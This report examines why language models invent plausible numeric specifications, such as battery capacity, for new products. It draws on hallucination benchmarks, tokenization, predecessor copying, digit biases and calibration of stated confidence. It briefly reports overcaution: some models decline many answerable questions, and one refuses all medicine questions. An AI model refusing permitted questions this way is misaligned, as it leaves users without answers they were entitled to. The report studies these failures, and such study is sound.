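Product lines also make it harder to decide which products count as known to a model. A model can guess from the name alone that Orrin makes the Orrin 9, and probably which operating system it runs. Those two guesses would be enough to classify the phone as known. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that guessing may have put some entities in the wrong group. With products, researchers would have to leave out attributes that a model could guess from the rest of the series.

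A direct test would compare four names: "Orrin 7", a phone covered in the training data; "Orrin 9", which has the same brand and a plausible number; "Orrin 40", which has the same brand and an implausible number; and "Zelvar 9", which has an unfamiliar brand. If the "known" latent were active on "Orrin 9" but not on "Zelvar 9", the difference would be due to the brand. If it were also active on "Orrin 40", the number would have little effect on it.

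The model could also mistake the new phone for an older one it recognizes. *HalluSAE* (2026) links individual sparse-autoencoder features to particular kinds of error, including "entity confusion".

### Tests with invented names

Benchmarks with invented names measure how often a model answers when it has nothing to recall. Bang and colleagues made two sets of such names for *HalluLens*. They made the first by recombining parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. For the second, they had language models invent businesses, events and product brands, such as the printer brand JetPrintIMIO, and kept only names that a web search did not find. They then asked 13 models to describe each one and counted how often a model accepted that it existed.

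| Model | All recombined names | Recombined medicine names only | Invented businesses, events and brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 41.8% | 14.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 90.3% | 78.0% |

All 13 models accepted recombined names more often than wholly invented ones, as one would expect if familiar parts made a name seem known. "Orrin 9" is also made of familiar parts. But the two sets of names also cover different subjects, and in several models most of the gap comes from species names. GPT-4o accepted 68.2% of the recombined animal names but only 21.8% of the recombined medicine names, hardly more than its rate for invented businesses, events and brands. Models also have other reasons to hold back on medicines. The two Gemma models refused to discuss any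 medicine, real or invented.

Only 50 of every 650 names in the second set are product brands, and Bang and colleagues give no separate result for them. Medicines are also commercial products, so the 2,000 recombined medicine names are the benchmark's closest equivalent to a large test of product names. The tested models date from 2024, so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

The researchers placed the invented businesses and events in cities and countries that books mention rarely, moderately or often. According to their appendix, models accepted more of the invented names in the moderately familiar places than in the others. The researchers suggest that models are least certain about what they know of these places. But they state the opposite in one sentence of the main text, so the result only weakly supports the idea that half-familiar products are the riskiest.

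*PhantomBench*, by Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen, is more recent and much larger. It contains 62,411 non-existent concepts, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are named entities such as events, conferences and creative works. A program built the entity names by combining a common pattern with a distinctive part of another name, as in "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". The researchers discarded the 28.3% of combinations that appeared in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. Since so many of the assembled names were already in use, a model can't safely assume that an unfamiliar but plausible product name is made up.

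Six widely used open models were tested on the full set and 17 others on parts of it. A response counted as a hallucination if it treated the concept as real without expressing enough doubt. The averages for the six hide large differences between models. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated in 73.3% of its responses and Mistral 7B in 33.9%, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so in only 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%.

A low rate does not prove that a model recognises gaps in its knowledge, because the model may decline many questions of all kinds. In another part of *HalluLens*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of questions answerable from Wikipedia, while GPT-4o refused 4.1%. Jung and Gonen found that the models that most often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones. Such a model would be of little use to someone asking about the Orrin 7, even though its training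 data describe the phone at length.

### Questions that take the product for granted

The wording of a question can affect whether a model answers it. Nearly every question about a numeric attribute presupposes that the product exists. For example, "What is the battery capacity of the Orrin 9?" leaves only the number open, while "Does the Orrin 9 exist?" leaves open whether there is such a phone.

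In *PhantomBench*, the six core models confabulated in 16.2% of their responses when asked whether a concept existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant, which assumes the concept is real.

Questions about dates are more like questions about battery capacity, because both ask for one specific value. In the published results, the rate for dates averages 22.0% across the six models, higher than for existence but well below the rate for meaning. Most of the gap between existence and dates comes from Gemma 3, and without it the averages are 10.2% for existence and 11.1% for dates. The researchers suggest that questions with a narrower range of possible answers lead to fewer made-up responses. If they are right, the result for meaning overstates how much a presupposition matters when someone asks for a figure.

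For some other models, though, the effect on dates was very large. The next table gives rates for a sample of 1,200 invented entities.

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it is | Asked for a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 38.0% | 25.7% |
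| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% |

When asked whether these entities existed, GPT-OSS 20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, wrongly accepted fewer than one in twenty, but when asked for a date, it supplied information in more than half of its responses. Llama 3.1 8B was more cautious about dates than about existence. A question that presupposes the entity exists is therefore a serious risk with some models and seems to make no difference with others.

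The Gemini models were the only proprietary ones in the study, and Google has since released newer versions. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all three questions in the table, so a newer model is not always more cautious. A larger model is not always more cautious either. When asked for dates, Qwen 3 14B confabulated in 10.0% of its responses and the 32B version in 33.4%.

These results suggest asking whether a phone exists before asking for its battery capacity. The benchmark questions were asked separately, however, so we don't know whether the first answer would change the second. If the phone is real but new, the model may also deny that it exists. A safer wording might be "What information do you have about the Orrin 9, if any?", which doesn't assume that the phone exists or require the model to decide whether it does.

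A refusal can also contain made-up facts. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 responses that counted as declining to answer. In 23 of them, the model also made specific claims about something related, and 11 of those 23 contained false or invented information. Similarly, a model might say it doesn't know the Orrin 9 and then offer a wrong battery capacity for the Orrin 8 as a guide. A benchmark that only records whether the model declined would count this response as a success.

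### From invented names to real products

Few product benchmarks exist, so it would help if invented names could stand in for real products that a model has barely read about. Jung and Gonen tested this idea by comparing how often eight models declined to answer questions about rare, common and invented concepts, across four question types and two groups of concepts. They called a real concept rare if it appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and common if it appeared at least 500 times.

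The rates for rare and invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common and invented ones. The models also declined to answer about rare and invented concepts in similar ways. The researchers sorted the refusals into five types, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting that the user had misspelled something. In the median model, changing the type of 9% of the refusals would have made the pattern for invented concepts match the pattern for rare ones. Matching the pattern for common concepts would have required changing 43%.

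The correlation is fairly good evidence that a model that makes things up about invented names will also answer too readily about rare ones. A near-cutoff product such as the Orrin 8 is likely to be rare in the training data, so the results are probably relevant to it. But the two rates can rise and fall together without being equal, so a model's 30% rate of making things up about invented concepts can't be used to estimate how often it would make up a figure for a new phone.

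Products may be harder than the benchmark's invented entities because their names are more convincing. Two people rated a sample of the names from 1 to 5 on how specific they sounded. The invented entities averaged 2.6 and rare real ones averaged 3.6. "Ava Tropical depression", for example, looks like a mistake, while "Orrin 9" looks like the name of a phone. Seven models confabulated more about invented concepts that closely resembled the real ones they were based on. The rank correlation was only 0.21, but it had the same sign in every model. If this pattern holds for products, the next number in a well-known series should be among the names most likely to get an answer.

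The right response also differs. *PhantomBench* counts a model as successful when it denies that an unfamiliar name exists, but the Orrin 9 does exist, so that denial would be false. Neither benchmark asks for a battery capacity, weight or price, so they measure how readily a model accepts an unfamiliar name rather than how often it gives a false figure for a real product.

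## Where the invented figure comes from

Suppose a model without a search tool gives the Orrin 9's battery capacity as 4850 mAh. Its training data didn't contain that figure for that phone, so something else must have made those four digits more probable than others.

### One figure, several tokens

The number of tokens in "4850" depends on the model. Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so "4850" becomes "485" and "0". The same number written as "4,850" becomes "4", "," and "850".

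Take a model that writes one digit at a time. It gives "4" a probability of 0.7 as the first digit. After "4" it gives "8" a probability of 0.4, after "48" it gives "5" a probability of 0.6, and after "485" it gives "0" a probability of 0.95. The probability of the whole number is the product:

0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.95 ≈ 0.16

The model therefore gives about 84% of its probability to other answers, but the reader sees only one exact figure.

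Choosing the most probable digit at each step doesn't always produce the most probable number. Suppose the remaining 0.3 probability for the first digit goes to "5", and the three zeros after it have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98. The number 5000 then has a probability of about 0.25, higher than that of 4850. But software that always takes the most probable next digit starts with "4", so it never writes 5000. Software that draws each digit at random, in proportion to its probability, would write 5000 about one time in four and 4850 about one time in six.

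*Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* shows token probabilities for the height of Mount Bartle Frere in Australia. A 2016 survey measured it at 1,611 metres, but some websites still give an older figure of 1,622. After "1" and a comma, a version of GPT-3.5 gave "611" a probability of 75.3% and "622" a probability of 23.7%. For GPT-4o, the probabilities were 99.3% and 0.7%, and it wrote the older height in six of 500 runs. Both models had learned the correct height as well as the old one, whereas a model has no correct figure for the Orrin 9.

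### What the model has computed before the first digit

A model writes a number digit by digit, but it has already computed a good deal about the number before writing the first digit. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama 2 7B a series of numbers to continue, repeating this with many series. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the model's next number from its activations at the end of each series. Llama 2 uses one token per digit, so its first token doesn't show how long the number will be. The probe still identified the order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. A similar probe could estimate how widely the model's answers would vary across many runs.

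The probe predicted the average of many answers more accurately than the number formed by always taking the most likely digit. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this number is a by-product of writing one digit at a time, which fits the example of 4850 and 5000.

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30, and it answered 17. When they strengthened one neuron just before the answer, the model wrote 15. Both answers begin with 1, and the edit had ended before the model processed that digit, so the edit must have influenced the second digit through the model's stored internal state. This was a selected case, and on a new prompt the same edit shifted the probabilities but left the answer at 17.

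### How models represent numeric attributes

A model's activations also contain information about the size of a numeric attribute. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) studied six attributes, including birth year, population and elevation, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each. It looked for directions in the activations that predicted the number a model would state. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions accounted for 91% of the variation in stated birth years. Elevation was much harder to predict, with only 43% of the variation accounted for.

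The researchers then shifted the activations along such directions and asked the questions again. The model's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year moved from the correct 1902 to 1929, then 1957 and then 2012. Its answer for the population of the German town of Zittau jumped from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The last two figures are past populations of China and the world, and Heinzerling and Inui suggest that they came up because they are frequent in the training data. If batteries work the same way, a rough value just under 5,000 mAh could turn into a figure common in the training data, such as 4,850 or 5,000. But the experiments covered only popular subjects, so they don't show what happens with an unfamiliar name.

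Different attributes partly share the same directions. Shifting birth year, for example, also changed the stated year of death. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* that models tend to exaggerate real correlations between attributes. Expensive phones often have larger batteries, so a model that associates the name "Orrin 9" with expensive phones might overstate the phone's battery capacity as well as its price.

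### Five possible sources

The model's rough value for a phone it has never read about could come from at least five sources. These lead to different answers for the Orrin 9, whose true battery capacity is 5,200 mAh.

| Source | Likely answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The predecessor's figure | 4,850 mAh | Experiments on similar facts, and an informal test with processors |
| The trend across generations | 5,100 mAh | Models can continue a series of numbers in the prompt |
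| A typical value for phones | 5,000 mAh | Experiments with multiple-choice questions, not figures |
| Rumours in the training data | Whatever the leaks gave | Known to be possible, but not measured for products |
| General digit habits | A rounder figure, or one with smaller digits | Arithmetic, investment advice and grading |

The trend figure assumes that capacity rises by another 250 mAh, as it did from the Orrin 7 to the Orrin 8.

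A single answer rarely shows where the figure came from. An answer of 5,000 mAh could be a typical value, a leak or a rounded guess, whereas 4,850 points more clearly to the Orrin 8. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* compares a model's answer with everyone who has held a post, such as coach of a football club, to see whether it was ever true. Comparing an answer with the figures for every earlier phone in a range would similarly identify those the model may have copied. With answers for a few hundred products, researchers could then check whether they follow the predecessor, the trend or the category average.

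### The 2023 test of imaginary products

In 2023, a journalist asked several chatbots about nonexistent processors, graphics cards and phones with plausible names. Tom's Hardware published the results in *Google and Bing AI Bots Hallucinate AMD 9950X3D, Nvidia RTX 5090 Ti*.

Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, compared two imaginary processors, the Core i9-15900K and the Ryzen 9 9950X3D. Its figures seemed to exactly match those of two current processors, the Core i9-13900K and the Ryzen 9 7950X3D. Bing Chat appears to have copied the figures from these predecessors, but perhaps not from memory, because one of the sources it cited was the magazine's own comparison of the two current chips.

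Google's Bard gave the 9950X3D 32 MB of L3 cache and a top speed of 5 GHz. It may have used typical values for processors, because the real 7950X3D had 128 MB and 5.7 GHz, and copying those figures or extending an upward trend would have given higher ones. Bard also priced an "RTX 5090 Ti" graphics card at $2,499 and a "Radeon 9900 XT" at $1,999. It gave the Radeon 16,384 CUDA cores, though only Nvidia's cards have CUDA cores. Bard probably took that number from the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best card at the time, which has exactly that many.

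Bard did better with phones. It usually said that future models such as the iPhone 18 were not yet released, though it then offered a table of "rumored specs". Google's experimental search summaries treated the iPhone 18 as real and linked to websites with pages about it. One of those pages listed a 50-megapixel camera, so in that case the invented figure came from the web. ChatGPT declined every comparison because its training data ended in 2021 and did not include the products.

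A few questions from one journalist don't give error rates, and Google and Microsoft have since replaced both chatbots. More recent tests with invented names suggest the problem persists. The Gemini models in *PhantomBench*, for example, sometimes supplied information about invented entities. In Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots*, only one of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude recognised that the idiom was fake. Neither test asked for product specifications, so they don't show whether a current model would still attribute an old processor's figures to a new one.

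### Copying from a predecessor

The best explanation for copying comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They studied pairs of facts with nearly the same wording, one of them much more common in the training data. In such pairs, a model can give too little weight to the words that differ and complete the rarer sentence with the answer to the common one. For the Orrin 7 and 8, their measure of this error would be

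R = P(4,600 | question about the Orrin 8) / P(4,600 | question about the Orrin 7)

If the model gives 4,600 a probability of 0.9 for the Orrin 7 and 0.36 for the Orrin 8, R is 0.4. A value near 1 would mean the model hardly distinguishes the two phones.

The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial facts, with the common fact appearing between 2 and 100 times as often as the rare one. R rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 increased the error as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. R also rose when the two facts shared more of their wording. In the phrase "The battery capacity of the Orrin 8 is", only the "8", one word of eight, distinguishes the phone from its predecessor.

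In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, larger models made this error more often. That seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall rare topics better. But Zhang and colleagues trained their models on a small artificial dataset, while Smith and colleagues tested finished models. It isn't clear which result would hold for phones.

Overshadowing applies most directly to the Orrin 8, which has a few training pages of its own. The Orrin 9 has none, so the model has no correct figure for those of earlier phones to overshadow. It can only rely on what the question has in common with questions about earlier phones, which makes a figure from one of those phones a natural answer.

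Error counts from finished models are consistent with copying. *FactNet* (2026) attributes 34% of wrong answers to confusion between related entities, such as those with similar names, and another 24% to distorted values, such as a wrong number with the right unit. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40–70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer.

Popularity alone does not explain these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists, and the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was more famous than the correct one. The paper attributes the mistakes to specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award. For phones, the association between "Orrin", "battery" and "4,850" may therefore matter more than how well known the Orrin 8 is.

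Models also keep giving older answers for some time after a fact changes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on changes in fields such as medicine, law and software. All had perfect or near-perfect scores on long-settled changes. On recent ones, accuracy fell to 61% for a small Qwen model and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, although the recent questions may also have been harder.

A number in the question can make an old figure more likely. When the prompt about Mount Bartle Frere began with a sentence about having $1,622 in a bank account, GPT-4o's probability for the outdated height rose from 0.7% to 67.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro still gave the correct height. Takagi and colleagues found a similar effect when they put questions and answers about other people or places before a question. The models' answers tended to follow the average of the numbers shown, and this effect was stronger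 with more examples and in smaller models. A shopper who writes "My Orrin 8 has 4,850 mAh, so what does the Orrin 9 have?" might make a copied answer more likely.

### Trends and typical values

To extend a trend, a model would have to recall 4,600 and 4,850, notice the increase of 250 and add it again. The experiments on number series show that models can continue a series in the prompt, but not that they recall one when asked about the next product. In the 2023 test, Bard did reason this way in words when it judged that the iPhone 18 would probably be faster than its rival "based on the performance of previous models", but it did not derive a figure from them.

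The evidence for typical values is more systematic. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four-option multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject, the closer the model came to splitting its probability evenly between B and C.

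Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". When the question gives the model no useful information, the model can still reduce its average training penalty by matching how often each answer occurs among unfamiliar examples. For example, if 40% of the unfamiliar phones in the fine-tuning data had a 5,000 mAh battery, the best blind guess would give 5,000 a probability of 40% for every unfamiliar phone.

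The experiment did not use numeric answers. The name "Orrin 9" also gives a model some information because the brand is familiar, so the model's answer could combine what is typical of phones with what is typical of Orrin phones.

### Digit habits

In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

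P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) examined whether models pick up this pattern. Digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte training corpus, closely followed the law. The researchers then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic and sequence problems whose correct answers, overall, contained each digit from 0 to 9 equally often.

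The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. The skew was stronger at the first wrong digit, which suggests that models are especially likely to write common digits when the calculation fails.

Shao and colleagues traced the preference mainly to neurons in the later layers that favour particular digits. These neurons' combined preference for each digit had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit's frequency in the corpus. The researchers then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The table shows the effect on problems whose answer was a root rounded to the nearest whole number.

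| Model | Share of digits that were 1, before | After | Questions corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.19% | +0.15 points |
| Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 10.7% | 0.35% | −0.08 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.3% | 13.5% | 4.96% | −0.80 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5% | 15.3% | 1.94% | +0.04 points |

All four models wrote fewer 1s, but their accuracy hardly changed. In Qwen2.5 7B, the intervention corrected about 5% of the answers and must have turned nearly 6% from right to wrong. Almost any disturbance will correct some wrong answers, so the corrections alone are weak evidence that these neurons cause some of the errors. The researchers also found that most of the corrected answers had originally contained a wrong small digit, which strengthens the case. They do not claim to have proved that digit frequencies in the corpus created the bias.

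The study tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and sequence tasks, not product facts. Most phone battery capacities begin with 4 or 5, and what a model has learned about phones probably outweighs a slight general preference for 1 as the first digit. The preference might affect prices more, since $899 and $1,099 are both plausible for the same phone.

Models also favour round numbers in some tasks. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), models without web search recommended how to divide investments, and 89–100% of their percentages were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% an even spread would give. With search, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 models. In *CBEval* (2024), a model that graded essays also preferred multiples of 5, and models most often gave 65 out of 100.

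The preference for round numbers depends on the task. When asked to pick any number, post-trained models avoid round numbers while base models do not, according to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026). Rounding is also normal in investment advice, and many phones really do have 5,000 mAh batteries, so a round battery figure is weak evidence that a model favors round numbers. A clearer sign would be a model giving exactly 200 grams as the weight of many unfamiliar phones.

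### Why a near miss is hard to catch

A reader with a general idea of phone batteries would reject 48,500 mAh, but to reject 4,850 mAh they would have to know the Orrin 9's actual capacity. The invented figure is only 6.7% too low and has the right unit and number of digits. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) found that most wrong numbers in HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, had as many digits as the correct ones. The makers of HaluEval deliberately induced those errors, so the result may not hold for spontaneous ones. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) gives the example of a model that states 6% economic growth when the official figure is 5.7%.

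In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students seemed to catch obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones in unfamiliar subjects. Someone who asks about a new phone's battery usually doesn't know the figure, so they may also miss a subtle error.

A quick check can seem to confirm a copied figure. A web search for "Orrin" and "4,850 mAh" would find real reviews of the Orrin 8. Bing Chat's answer about the imaginary 9950X3D likewise cited a real article about a different processor. The reader has to check that both the number and the product match the source.

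A figure identical to the predecessor's is a reason to check, but it may still be correct. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X3D, released in March 2025, has the same 128 MB of L3 cache and 5.7 GHz top speed as the 7950X3D, so copying the older chip's figures would have given the right answer for those two specifications.

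## Whether a model's confidence holds for numbers

An invented battery capacity would do less harm if the model also reliably indicated how likely the figure was to be wrong. A shopper could then accept 4,600 mAh for the Orrin 7 and look up the figure for the Orrin 9. Models do give such indications, but they are harder to interpret for numbers than for names, because a wrong number can still be close. The Orrin 8's battery holds 4,850 mAh, so 4,840 and 2,000 are both wrong, but only 2,000 would mislead a buyer.

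### Four ways to read confidence

One measure of confidence is the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. This measure applies only to those exact digits. If a model assigns a probability of 0.3 each to 4,840, 4,850 and 4,860 mAh, the probability of its answer is only 0.3, even though the total probability of a value within 10 mAh of 4,850 is 0.9. Many commercial services also don't show users these probabilities.

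A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the meaning of that percentage depends on how close an answer must be to count as right. A model might reasonably be 30% sure that a battery's capacity is exactly 4,850 mAh and 95% sure that it is within 250 mAh of that. Benchmarks usually set a strict boundary between right and wrong answers. For example, the grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) accept anything from 118,000 to 122,000 for a paper with 120,000 citations, and reject both 113,000 and 100,000.

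Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears. This works well for names, but ten runs could give ten different battery capacities between 4,950 and 5,050 mAh. Agreement would be only 10%, even though all the answers are within about 2% of each other. Grouping equivalent answers is also harder for numbers. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), the software that usually does this often fails to match a number in digits with the same number in words, and wrongly merges dates that are close together.

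A stated range, such as "between 4,700 and 4,900 mAh, with 90% confidence", is the best measure of confidence for most numbers. Its width shows how far off the model's estimate might be. Ranges work less well for core counts, since "8 to 10 cores" includes 9, which the maker may not sell.

### Calibration error, coverage and the Winkler score

To measure the calibration of stated percentages, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

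calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error, weighted by the share of answers in each group, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. That error doesn't show whether the model was too sure or not sure enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, which is the average confidence minus the accuracy. Here it is 78% − 71% = 7 points.

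For ranges, the simplest measure is coverage, the share that contain the true number. Ranges given with 90% confidence should have a coverage of 90%. But a model could reach 100% by always answering "between 0 and a million mAh". The Winkler interval score, named after the statistician Robert Winkler, prevents this by penalising width as well as misses:

score = (upper bound − lower bound) + (2/α) × distance from the range to the true number

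Here α is the share of misses that the stated confidence allows. At 90% confidence, α is 0.1, so each mAh between the range and the true number adds 20 points to the score. The distance is zero if the range contains the true number, and lower scores are better. The Orrin 9's true capacity is 5,200 mAh.

| Range given with 90% confidence | Width | Distance to 5,200 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,700–4,900 mAh | 200 | 300 | 200 + 20 × 300 = 6,200 |
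| 4,400–5,400 mAh | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5,100–5,300 mAh | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 0–20,000 mAh | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| exactly 5,000 mAh | 0 | 200 | 20 × 200 = 4,000 |

Because of the factor of 20, an honest range gets the best score on average. Lowering the bottom of the range by 1 mAh always adds 1 point for width, and removes 20 points if the true capacity is below the range. This lowers the average score only if the true capacity has more than a 5% chance of being below the range. The same applies at the top, so the best range leaves out a 5% chance on each side.

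Raw scores can't be compared between attributes, because a miss of 100 means something different for a price than for a battery. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) solves this by taking the logarithm of every number before scoring. The first range in the table then scores about 1.23 and the second about 0.20, whatever the unit.

### Ranges that are too narrow

The ranges that models give usually miss the true value more often than their stated confidence implies. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FermiEval, a benchmark of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is an exponent of ten, so the correct answer for the pennies is 13, meaning 10¹³. Across 500 test questions, the ranges that several small commercial models gave with 99% confidence contained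 the true answer only 65% of the time on average.

Asking for higher confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% when it asked for 95%, and 64% when it asked for 99%.

Epstein and colleagues explain this with what they call a perception tunnel. In their account, a model can infer a full spread of plausible values from what it has learned, but in each run it uses a randomly positioned slice of that spread as if it were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range covers 99% of 65%, or about 64%, and a 90% range covers about 59%. Whatever confidence level the prompt requests, the range leaves out the extreme values outside the slice, so coverage levels off near the size of the slice.

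The account fits the flat coverage, but it is an assumption, and the researchers did not look for such a slice inside a model. If it is correct, asking the model many times would help. For a 90% range, one would take the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. With enough runs, these two values approach the ends of the full spread's 90% range. But the full spread can still be wrong. If a model bases its estimate for the Orrin 9 on the Orrin 8's battery, more runs would only describe that mistaken estimate more accurately.

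Coverage rose to between 85% and 90% when the researchers used GPT-4o mini's probabilities for the first token of its answer. They added up the probabilities of the most likely integers until the total reached the requested confidence. At 90% confidence, however, the ranges were so wide that the Winkler score got worse. The first token is enough for an exponent such as 13, but a battery capacity may need several tokens.

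FermiEval tested models that are now old, and the smallest possible error in its answers is a factor of ten. *QuantSightBench* tests newer models on ordinary quantities and is closer to asking about a post-cutoff product. Its 1,000 questions cover figures, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply, that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models could search a collection of news articles before giving a 90% range.

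None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, while GPT-5.4 reached 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

All the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so a range's width gave some indication of the error. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without specifying a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2% and its score on the logarithmic scale worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. A shopper who wants a range for a new phone's battery may therefore get a better one by asking for 90% confidence. More reasoning helped some models but not others. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's barely changed.

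The confidence percentages that models state about events after their cutoff are also too high. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. Answers given with more than 90% confidence were wrong 15–32% of the time, depending on the model. The calibration errors Nel reports are less trustworthy. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave only one figure below 50%, so it probably reported its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen.

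### Confidence when an answer has to be closer

A model's confidence in a number should fall as the required precision rises. Michael and colleagues tested this with LifeEval, which describes a hypothetical person to a model by sex and minimum age, such as a man who has reached 80. The model predicts the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables by adding up the chances of dying at each age within the allowed distance of the prediction.

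| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | Average true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the strictest and the loosest condition, the true probability rose by 82 points and the stated confidence by only 46. The models were far too sure of precise predictions and not sure enough of loose ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. It can arise simply because confidence follows accuracy only loosely, without any wish to look clever.

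The five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did much better than the other six. Their average calibration error was 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the others, and their confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. Claude Haiku 3 did worst, and its overconfidence rose almost point for point with the difficulty of the question, so its stated confidence must have stayed nearly the same. The models without reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, so small differences between their percentages mean little.

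LifeEval's questions are all of one kind, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. The effect also appeared in the study's other tests, where models were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on hard logic problems. If the effect holds for products, a model would be most overconfident about exact specifications, since an exact figure allows no error. For example, a model might be underconfident when it says it is 80% sure the Orrin 9's battery is within 500 mAh of 5,000, but far too confident when it says it is 60% sure the capacity is exactly 5,000 mAh.

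### What post-training does to confidence

Base models are often well calibrated when their confidence is measured by how often their repeated answers agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain this by arguing that training would already have made any simple correction to a base model's probabilities, for whole answers as well as single tokens. For example, if a model gave its most common answer 70% of the time but that answer was right only 60% of the time, the model could reduce its training penalty by making the answer less likely. The argument holds if the model can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer.

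The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and ran more than 650 evaluations with different models, datasets and answer styles. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether the questions were trivia, hard factual questions or school mathematics problems. Since the mathematics problems have numeric answers, a numeric answer doesn't by itself make a model poorly calibrated. When base models wrote out their reasoning before solving a mathematics problem, they became underconfident because they couldn't predict their final answer in advance.

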